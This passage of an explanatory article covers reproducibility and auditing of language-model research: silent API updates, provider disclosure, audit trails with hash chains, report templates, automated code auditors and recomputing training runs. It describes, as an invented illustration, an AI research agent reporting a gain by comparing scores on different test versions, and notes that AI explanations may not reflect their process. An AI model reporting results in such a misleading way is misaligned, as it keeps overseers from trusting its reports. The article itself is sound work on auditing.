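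The flagging rule will also miss some changes. A model that changed slightly every day might never pass the threshold, and a provider could shorten long answers without affecting the first token. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) propose tests that need only the generated text, a kind of check that a later section covers.

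Hourly monitoring of one endpoint with this method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. In laboratory tests on five small open models, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of further training.

### When do changes affect results?

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeated one scientific task over 18 months. They asked four GPT models to predict a material's bandgap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, from its chemical formula. The prompts and test materials stayed the same throughout. For each model, they averaged the prediction error over all the test dates and reported the largest deviation from that average:

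| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| GPT, fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute the 43 percent deviation to a change in the GPT-4o endpoint on 20 November 2024. The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because the researchers don't separate the effect of updates from the chance variation that remains after running each question ten times. The maximum deviation also tends to grow with the number of test dates.

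Updating a model can reverse a study's conclusion as well as change its numbers. Kaplan describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which can be redirected to a different version. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

In the best-known early measurement, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were explicitly different, although Chishti and colleagues cite the result as a change "without any version change". The result is therefore evidence that updates can change a model's performance, but not that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed snapshot.

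The fall also doesn't show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. A test that runs each reply unedited will fail a correct program if the reply includes an explanation or formatting marks around the code. In Chishti and colleagues' tests of Claude, some versions similarly added explanations even though the prompt asked for code only. This change in behaviour breaks software that runs the replies automatically, but a person could delete the extra text and find the program as good as before.

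A model can change without its answers showing it. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice that was partly harmful. Even when up to three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers to Kaplan's test questions looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, although measurements inside the network had shifted steadily. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, its answers shifted too. A rerun with only one reasoning setting can therefore reproduce the old result even though the weights have changed.

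### Can outsiders link an answer to an evaluation?

Companies publish safety evaluations of their models, and readers assume that the results apply to the models they use. Justifying that assumption requires a chain of custody, which is evidence linking the evaluated model to the served one. To see whether outsiders could establish it, Abraham and Bucknall created the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what providers disclose. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, using public documents and ordinary API access.

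| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind its aliases | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to verify which evaluation applies to a given API response | 0 |

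OpenAI had the highest score, 23 out of 37 points, but its safety report on GPT-5 doesn't specify which model snapshot produced which result. The report gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

Only Anthropic named the snapshot it tested. The company says in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it evaluated the final released version, although some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust Anthropic to serve the same weights, system prompt and filters through the API.

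These scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that a company secretly changed a model. One person assigned all the scores, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies independently. Abraham and Bucknall also found that the terms of six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage outside tests.

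Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, offers a stronger form of identification. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so a researcher can record the hash and later request the same version. The researcher still relies on Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies, but the example shows that permanent identifiers are practical.

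Abraham and Bucknall propose that specified changes should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. A later section covers rules under which regulators approve updates in advance.

### What happened to 85 published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 85 articles that used language models, from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that seemed complete. The researchers could run only five of the 18 packages. They partly reproduced the results of two of those five studies and could not reproduce the other three.

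Most of the losses had nothing to do with changes to models. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data, and another 15 provided too little to recover the experiment. The 18 packages that looked usable had these problems, often several at once:

| Problem | Packages affected |
|---|---|
| Missing files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting software versions | 6 |
| Faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
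| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not execute | 2 |
| Poor handling of errors | 2 |
| A retired outside service | 1 |

Two of the five packages with retired models still ran in part, using other models. The remaining three each had at least one other problem, so no package that failed to run had a retired model as its only recorded problem. Half of the papers with ACM's badge for reusable artifacts no longer met the badge's requirements a year later. Better files would have helped more of these studies than longer access to old models.

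For the five packages that ran, Angermeir and colleagues repeated each experiment up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95 percent of the results of these runs. This is a strict test for a study with many figures. One of the partly reproduced studies had 25 of 32 figures inside the range. If the figures varied independently, even a perfect rerun would get all 32 inside only about a fifth of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

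Other differences were too large for a strict test to explain. One study had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9 percent of Python programs into other languages, but in the reruns the figure was 46 to 55 percent. The paper hadn't specified a version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues chose `gpt-4-0613`. They also had to build the software environment in which the translated programs ran. The model version, the environment or a fault in the original study might explain the drop. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* had warned in 2023 that when a rerun on a newer model fails, nobody can tell whether the model or the original research is responsible.

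Another study's conclusion changed when its experiments were rerun. The researchers had proposed adding information about a program's structure to prompts for summarising code. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP worse than those from a simpler prompt. The original researchers hadn't specified which version of GPT-3.5 they used, and Angermeir and colleagues suspect that the version chosen for the reruns needs different prompting. The method may have improved summaries with the old version, but it doesn't do so in general.

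The reruns now face the same problem. They relied mainly on `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` and `gpt-4-0613`, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for both, about six months after Angermeir and colleagues presented their findings at a conference.

### How much warning do users get?

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a programming model, three days later. AI Snake Oil found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After criticism, OpenAI offered researchers continued access by application. At the time, it kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months.

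Notice periods are now longer. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown. It may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a retired model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, but cloud companies that serve Claude can set their own dates. Amazon's service, for example, listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API.

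Google's notice periods vary. In February 2026 it announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 11 days, and it then redirected the name to the next version. It gave more than three months' notice for its Gemini 2.0 models. A model can also become unavailable to new researchers without being retired. Since September 2026, Google has limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had actively used it before. An independent team that never used the model therefore cannot repeat an experiment run on it, even though the original team still can.

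Six months' notice gives a business time to switch models, but research often takes longer. A model may be gone before a study that used it has passed peer review and another team has decided to repeat it. OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models public again at some point. For now, only Anthropic could use the weights to repeat an old result.

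### Do open weights solve the problem?

Researchers can avoid forced updates by downloading a model and keeping their own copy. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, advise psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise their reporting. Venugopal and colleagues suggest using fixed open-weight models for work that needs long-term stability, though users need more computing resources to run them.

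The advice is good for studies that could use any capable model, such as a test of whether a prompting method helps, but it works only if the researchers control the software that runs the model. Researchers who use an open model through a hosting company still depend on that company, and most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues flagged were in open models served this way. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the number format it used for each model. It serves OpenAI's open model `gpt-oss-120b` in the MXFP4 format, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing a format. A paper that names only `gpt-oss-120b` therefore doesn't fully identify what produced its answers.

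Even with a private copy of the model, researchers can replicate a result exactly only on the same software and hardware, because rounding differs between systems. But the copy removes the largest uncertainty, because if a later rerun gives a different result, they know the weights didn't change.

An open model can't replace a closed one when the closed product is the subject of the study. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice has to test ChatGPT, including its system prompt and filters. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that how much researchers need to know about a model depends on the type of inference they want to make, and that researchers often don't explain why they chose an open or closed model.

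A study of a closed product should state the period that its claims cover, as Zhao's auditable claims do. The claim "In March 2026, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4 percent of these questions" remains true after an update, but without the date, readers couldn't tell which version it described. If a rerun in September finds 1 percent, both figures may be correct.

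## What does an audit of a method examine?

An audit of a method examines the records a team kept while producing a result, including its plan, data, prompts, code, outputs and decisions. The auditor checks whether the team did what it reported and whether the reported numbers follow from its files. The auditor can still do this after a provider has withdrawn the model, as long as the records survive. The approach comes from research on people, which could never be repeated exactly.

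### Origins in interview studies

Qualitative researchers study people's experiences and behaviour, mainly through interviews and observation, and report their findings more in words than in numbers. Carcary (2009), in *The Research Audit Trial*, explains that nobody can recreate the exact conditions of such a study. Even the same people would be unlikely to give identical answers, because taking part may have changed how they think about the subject.

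In their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*, Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed adapting the financial audit to research. An accountant audits a company by comparing its accounts with invoices, contracts and bank statements, without repeating the year's trading. A researcher can keep an audit trail, a time-ordered record of the data and decisions behind a study, so that an outsider can follow it from the raw material to the conclusions.

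Lincoln and Guba took their list of records from Halpern, whose unpublished 1983 dissertation set out a procedure for such audits. (*Auditing quality of research in social sciences* (2008) later redesigned the procedure, with guidelines for both the researcher and the auditor.) UConn's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching page from the University of Connecticut, gives examples for Halpern's six categories:

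- raw data, such as recordings, field notes and survey results
- products of the analysis, such as summaries and working hypotheses
- products of synthesis, such as themes, findings and the final report
- notes on the research process and methods
- material about intentions, such as the original proposal
- material about the development of instruments, such as pilot studies and draft forms

Most of this carries over to AI. The raw data are the test questions and the model's answers, the proposal is an analysis plan, and the pilot studies are trial runs and draft prompts. The auditor again judges whether the process was acceptable and checks whether the data support the findings. A team can pass one of these checks and fail the other, for example by running a careful experiment but copying the wrong score into its paper.

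AI experiments are in some ways easier to audit than interview studies. A saved answer from a language model is the complete output, while a recording misses much of what happened in an interview. An auditor can recompute a model's score on a mathematics test exactly, without having to judge, as in an interview study, whether a theme is a reasonable reading of what people said. Software can write much of the log automatically, and if the model is still available, an auditor who doubts an entry can rerun that part of the experiment.

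Software can't record why people made their choices, though. Carcary distinguishes a physical audit trail, which documents the stages of a study and its main decisions about method, from an intellectual one, which documents how the researcher's thinking developed. Automatic logs may show that a team switched checkpoints, but not why, unless someone wrote the reason down. If an AI agent made the choice, asking it to explain afterwards may not help. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) warns that a generated explanation need not reflect the process that produced the answer.

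Carcary (2009) noted that researchers recommended audit trails but rarely kept them. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, suspect that the main obstacle was the unpaid and unrewarded work of keeping records. They argue that AI tools can now do much of this work cheaply, but they did not measure the saving.

### What a complete record contains

A methodology record for an AI experiment needs at least the following items. If any is missing, the auditor will have a question they can't answer.

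| Item | What the team records | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question and analysis plan | The claim, main measure, number of runs and criterion for success, dated before the first run | Whether the team changed the comparison after seeing results |
| Data | The source, version and filtering of the training and test sets | Whether both methods faced the same questions, and whether training included any of them |
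| Prompts and templates | The full text sent to the model, including system prompts and worked examples | Whether one method got more help than the other |
| Code | The exact version, and the version of every software library | Whether the program does what the paper describes |
| Settings and seeds | Learning rate, temperature, length limits, hardware and seeds | Whether both methods had comparable conditions and tuning |
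| Model | The snapshot or copy of the weights, the provider and the dates of use | Which system the result describes |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, labelled by question and run | Whether the scores add up |
| Scoring rules | The answer key and grading program, or the grading model and its prompt | Whether correct answers, and only those, earned credit |
| Failed and discarded runs | Every run the team started, how it ended and why the team left it out | Whether the average covers only the favourable runs |
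| Human decisions | Who decided what, when, why, and which results they had already seen | Whether knowledge of the results influenced the choice |

The plan has to come first because a team that already knows the results can choose a test that its method passes. Zhou and Yu describe a study of provincial funding guidelines in which the team chose its main test and defined failure in advance, then ran the test on documents from years it had never read. The method failed, so the team withdrew the claim and stopped work, as its rule required. Zhou and Yu were reporting on their own laboratory and had no comparison group, so the case shows only that a team can hold itself to such a rule, not that the rule leads to better research.

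Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as discovering that a test question has no correct answer. Zhou and Yu's rules require anyone who proposes a substantive change to record whether they have already seen the relevant results. If they have, the team reports the results under both the old rule and the new one, so readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

Prompts and other configuration need version numbers just as code does. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose AI assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt template and settings it used, who approved its release, and whether anyone made emergency changes. In many organisations this information is scattered across experiment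 logs, configuration files and emails. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, in the same record as the technical changes.

Failed runs can change a result even if nobody hides them. Suppose a team starts ten runs, seven finish with an average score of 65, and three crash. The average stays 65 if the team leaves out the crashed runs, but falls to 45.5 if it counts them as zeros. Either choice may be defensible, depending on whether the method or a power cut caused the crashes. Zhou and Yu use separate codes for data that someone should have collected but didn't, data that don't apply, data still on their way, and data that failed a check. Their rules forbid silently replacing a missing value with a zero.

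The record also has to connect to the published paper. In Zhou and Yu's workflow, a script assembles the text from registered source files, so nobody types a reported number by hand. A second program repeats the assembly in a clean environment and compares the two documents byte for byte. This catches copying errors, but not a wrong number in a source file, which would appear in both documents.

### How hashes reveal later changes

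An auditor can't rely much on a record that the team could have rewritten after seeing the results. Ojewale and colleagues therefore require an audit trail to be tamper-evident, meaning that an auditor can detect later changes. Teams can make a trail tamper-evident with hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. SHA-256, the function Zhou and Yu use, turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash.

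Hashing each file separately would reveal a changed file, but a team could still delete an entry along with its hash. A hash chain prevents this by including the previous hash in each new one:

h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, entry_i is the new log entry and h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash. The last hash therefore depends on every entry and on their order.

In a toy version, the hash starts at zero. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 10, adding the new score, and dividing by 97. Suppose three runs score 61, 58 and 65, and someone later wants to make the log look better by raising the 58 or removing it.

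| Log | Hash after first entry | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 61, 58, 65 | 61 | 86 | 52 |
| Second score changed: 61, 64, 65 | 61 | 92 | 15 |
| Second run deleted: 61, 65 | 61 | 93 | none |

An auditor who knows that the last hash should be 52 will notice either change. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so a forger could soon find other scores that produce a last hash of 52. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, which makes such a search hopeless.

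The auditor has to get the original hash, 52, from somewhere the team can't edit. Otherwise the team could change the log, recompute the chain and present 15 as the original. A team can avoid this suspicion by sending the latest hash to a journal or a public timestamping service while the experiment is still running. It doesn't have to reveal any files, because the hash alone is enough for a later comparison.

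Zhou and Yu found a gap of this kind in their own system. The last entry in one log had no such anchor, and both automatic audits still passed after someone changed a single byte of that entry. They added a checkpoint and a permanent marker at the end of the chain, plus a test that corrupts the byte and checks that the audit fails.

Harmless changes to a file also change its hash. One of Zhou and Yu's sealed files contained its own creation time, so its hash changed whenever the software regenerated it. Zhou and Yu moved the time to a separate file. They also leave lists of sensitive words out of the hashed inventory, because an outsider could hash likely guesses and see which one matches.

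A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the log entries since the team anchored the last hash. It doesn't show that the entries were true when the team wrote them or that the team logged every run.

### What report templates fix and what they leave open

Most readers never see the full record and rely on a published report. A report template is a fixed list of items the report must cover, so readers can find the same information for different models and notice what is missing.

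The most widely used templates for documenting AI models are model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card gives basic details about a model, its performance and its known risks. The headings are standard, but the developer decides how much to write under each. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a model card describes one moment, usually the release, and that someone typically compiles it by hand. It won't show later changes or who approved them.

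McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a more detailed standard for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with humans or another baseline, and the conclusions. For example, a report should give the exact model version, the number of test questions, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the scores. Developers may withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it.

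Before the STREAM standard appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a relatively detailed report on a new model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared these reports with STREAM. They counted 23 criteria, treating alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, as one. Each of 16 criteria was met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but no report met any of the other seven. No report gave a sample test question, a full account of how testers prompted the model, or a specific result that would have refuted its conclusions.

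One of their examples shows how a missing explanation can mislead. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's report on its o3 model stated that it had used a version with one correct choice per question. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, as if the newer model were no better. The test's developer, SecureBio, later tested both models on a harder version that requires all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35. The easier version may have been unable to separate them. The report had disclosed the format, but STREAM also requires developers to say when they depart from a benchmark's standard method. (SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.)

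Under STREAM, the developer chooses the test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion even if the test it describes is poor.

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that reports describe the circumstances of an evaluation as well as its methods. An audit card covers six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. On the card, auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment.

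These scores don't measure how good an evaluation was. A report could get the full 2 points for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying the omission. This disclosure is still useful because readers can then decide how far to trust the result.

Conferences ask authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. It can make them say where their code is, but it relies on them to answer correctly. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI agent that tests the answers. Authors name the program and command behind each table or figure and say how much of the experiment their files support, since the files might support only a demonstration. The agent uses these entries to find the right code and plan checks that fit its budget. It then compares the code with the paper as well as the checklist,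 because the checklist may be wrong.

### Two scores from different tests

Qian and Ge give an invented example of a fault that is easy to see in a good record and easy to miss in a rerun. An AI research agent reports that its new method scores 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from 52.3 for the baseline, a gain of 5.8 points. The configuration files contain this information:

| | Score | Test set |
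|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.3 | `test_v1` |
| New method | 58.1 | `test` |

The baseline was scored on an older version of the test than the new method was. Both scores are correct, but the difference between them doesn't measure the improvement.

A reviewer who reruns the new method will get about 58.1 again and may conclude that the claim holds. Rerunning the baseline with the original script won't reveal the problem, because the script still loads the old test and returns 52.3. The reviewer would find the problem only by giving both methods the same questions, which someone writing an independent comparison would probably do by default.

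With the record, the auditor first confirms that the two scores match the log files, then compares the names of the test sets. In Qian and Ge's illustration, this takes about three seconds, while rerunning the method takes about 40 minutes on a GPU, so they recommend doing the quick checks first. The three seconds don't include the work of building the record or of finding out whether the check itself is reliable, both of which they count separately.

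The audit shows that the comparison is invalid, but the new method may still be better. If the current test is easier than the old one, the baseline might score 57, which would reduce the gain to 1.1 points. If the current test is harder, the baseline might score 50, and the gain would be 8.1 points. Someone has to run the baseline on the current test to find out. If the two versions share many questions and the team kept every answer, the auditor can at least compare the methods on the shared questions without running anything.

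Published scores often lack the details needed for such a check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that automatically collects reported results and assigns each score a path of up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a measure. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. A reader who sees two scores with different paths knows not to subtract one from the other, provided the people who reported them gave enough detail to tell the paths apart.

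Reuel and colleagues applied the system to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or prompt template. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the outside organisation supplied these settings in 16.6 percent of cases and the developer in none. A developer may have recorded a setting that its public report leaves out, but outsiders can't check it.

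Comparing reports from different organisations might reveal some errors, but 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5 percent in about half of cases.

### How accurate are automated audits?

Reading an unfamiliar program closely can take a reviewer days, and conferences receive thousands of papers. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues note that hardly anyone verifies the answers on conference checklists. They built AuditOwl, an AI agent that compares a paper's claims with its code. A separate pass then tries to refute each finding, and the report includes only those that survive. For about half of these, the agent also writes a small program that demonstrates the problem.

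Iversen and colleagues ran the agent AuditOwl on 100 randomly chosen experimental papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them. It reported 609 discrepancies in those papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between the paper's description and the code, but AuditOwl also found programming errors and serious faults in method. Only 8 percent of papers had code that it could find for every result it tried to trace.

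Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged two (1.7 percent) to be incorrect, and 10 percent to be either incorrect or trivial. The estimate for incorrect findings is rough because there were so few. If the findings were independent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 5.9 percent. Still, an author who receives an AuditOwl report should take each item seriously.

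The 1.7 percent figure concerns precision, the share of reported problems that are real, not recall, the share of real problems that the tool reports. A tool that reports one real error and misses nine others has perfect precision but a recall of 10 percent. Udell (2026) reports in *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* that the best model on SciCoQA, a benchmark of discrepancies between papers and code, found only 46.7 percent of 92 real cases. AuditOwl is a different system, so its recall could be higher or lower, but a paper with no AuditOwl findings may still have errors.

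A discrepancy may not affect a paper's conclusion, for example if the paper gives the wrong learning rate but both methods it compares used the same one. AuditOwl's 8 percent figure depends partly on the agent's skill at finding code, so it doesn't mean that the other 92 percent of results are wrong or untraceable. A code repository may also lack the raw outputs, discarded runs or reasons for decisions that a complete record would include.

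Running the code can make an audit more accurate. *Beyond the Text* (2026) tested ways to check whether the code supports the claims in papers written by AI agents. An audit that only read the code had high recall but raised many false alarms. ReAgent, a system that also ran experiments from the code, better balanced finding inconsistencies with avoiding false alarms. But running the code gives up part of the advantage of auditing, since the code has to work and somebody has to pay for the computing.

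Recall is easier to measure when researchers already know where the errors are. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did this for economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. They drew up a classification of research errors called CRED, then built a benchmark that measures how often AI models detect errors of those types. Recall on papers with a single error rose quickly:

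| Date | Recall of the best models |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 30 percent |
| February 2026 | About 83 percent |
| July 2026 | 99 percent |

The July result came from one model, Codex 5.6 Sol. The lowest price of finding half the errors has also fallen about 90-fold in a year.

A checker can have 99 percent recall even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain an error. A checker with 99 percent recall will flag nearly all 50, but if it also wrongly flags 10 percent of the 950 sound papers, it adds 95 false warnings, about two thirds of the total. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested precision separately, using an earlier model, so the 99 percent recall and that precision result don't describe the same checker.

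Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, as many real papers do. The benchmark also covers only the error types in the CRED classification, and its authors don't claim that the list is complete. An AI experiment can go wrong in ways that a policy study can't, such as training on the test questions or grading answers with a faulty program, so we can't simply apply the 99 percent figure to audits of AI methods.

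Tests with known errors can also be easier than real audits. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), for example, creates test cases by changing a sample size, removing a caveat or adding a claim about a check that nobody performed. Qian and Ge warn that a checker that finds conspicuous planted errors may still miss ordinary omissions.

Automated audits would save the most work if people had to review only the doubtful cases. People could safely skip a model's high-confidence findings only if its confidence matched how often it was right. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores were still too unreliable to use for deciding which papers need a human reviewer.

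## Can a result be checked without a full rerun or trust in the record?

Outsiders can check some results without repeating all the work or taking the team's files on trust. They can verify a written proof, for example, even if the model that produced it is secret. For a training run, an auditor can recompute a sample of the steps and compare the outcome with the saved checkpoints. Someone who has downloaded an open model can test whether a company's service responds like the downloaded copy.

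### Proofs from a secret model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, all produced by an internal model. Nobody outside the company can rerun that model, but readers can check the mathematics without it. Similarly, anyone can check the claim that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying the two numbers, whether the factors were found by luck or by months of searching.

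OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. Lean would have rejected a formal proof that contained such an error.

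When Lean checks a proof, it confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this is the same statement as in the paper, as the mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The blog's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious translation into Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

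That mistake is harmless, since Lean will never accept a proof of a false statement. A translation that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If it accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no numbers would qualify. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

OpenAI's release included Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Readers have to check the rest of the argument in the usual way.

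Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Xena's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

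Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to verify the statements. This takes much less work than checking every line of a proof, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

### Why safety has no such certificate

A valid proof stays valid however many other problems the model failed to solve, but a success rate depends on every attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 percent of them. Readers can't confirm the 4,000 figure from the proofs, so they have to rely on OpenAI or its logs.

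A reader can verify that method B answered a test question correctly, but one correct answer doesn't confirm that B beats method A by five points or show how B would do on new questions or in a new training run.

A claim that a model is safe covers even more cases. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. One dangerous answer refutes the claim that the model never gives any, but no number of harmless answers proves it. A tester who gets 1,000 harmless answers to randomly chosen prompts can rule out a danger rate above 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to prompts chosen the same way, and attackers don't choose theirs at random. Lean can't prove the claim either, because nobody has an exact definition of "dangerous answer" to write into the statement to be proved.

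### Recomputing part of a training run

Training is a long series of calculations, so an auditor can repeat some of them. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed this as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves, for instance after someone stole it. It works as follows:

1. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records the settings and the examples in each batch.
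2. The verifier loads one checkpoint and repeats the updates that lead to the next, using the same examples.
3. The verifier accepts this part of the run if the recomputed weights are within a set distance of the saved ones.

The verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks like random starting weights. Without this test, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present those steps as the whole run.

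The verifier can't require identical weights because rounding can change the results. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a calculation that returns 0 on one type of NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Jia and colleagues measured how such differences grow in a small image-recognition network. They repeated training with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, then measured the gap between the original and repeated networks as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained networks. The gap was about 0.1 percent after a single update and about 96 percent after the full run, so the repeated network ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. The verifier therefore checks short stretches of training and not just the final weights.

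A dishonest trainer could abuse the tolerance because each check starts from the trainer's own checkpoint and ignores earlier deviations. Suppose the tolerance is 1 percent of the distance between unrelated networks, and the run has 200 stretches. The trainer could push the weights by just under that amount in the same direction during every stretch and still pass all 200 checks. The pushes could add up to almost twice the distance between unrelated networks. Researchers later showed that people could forge these proofs by exploiting the allowance for rounding.

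### The chance of catching one false step

Suppose a run has N steps, one of them is false, and an auditor recomputes k different steps chosen at random. The chance that every choice misses the false step is

(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k)/(N − k + 1) = (N − k)/N

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of catching the false step is therefore k/N. The table gives the chance of finding at least one false step when the auditor checks 100 steps out of 10,000.

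| False steps in the run | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
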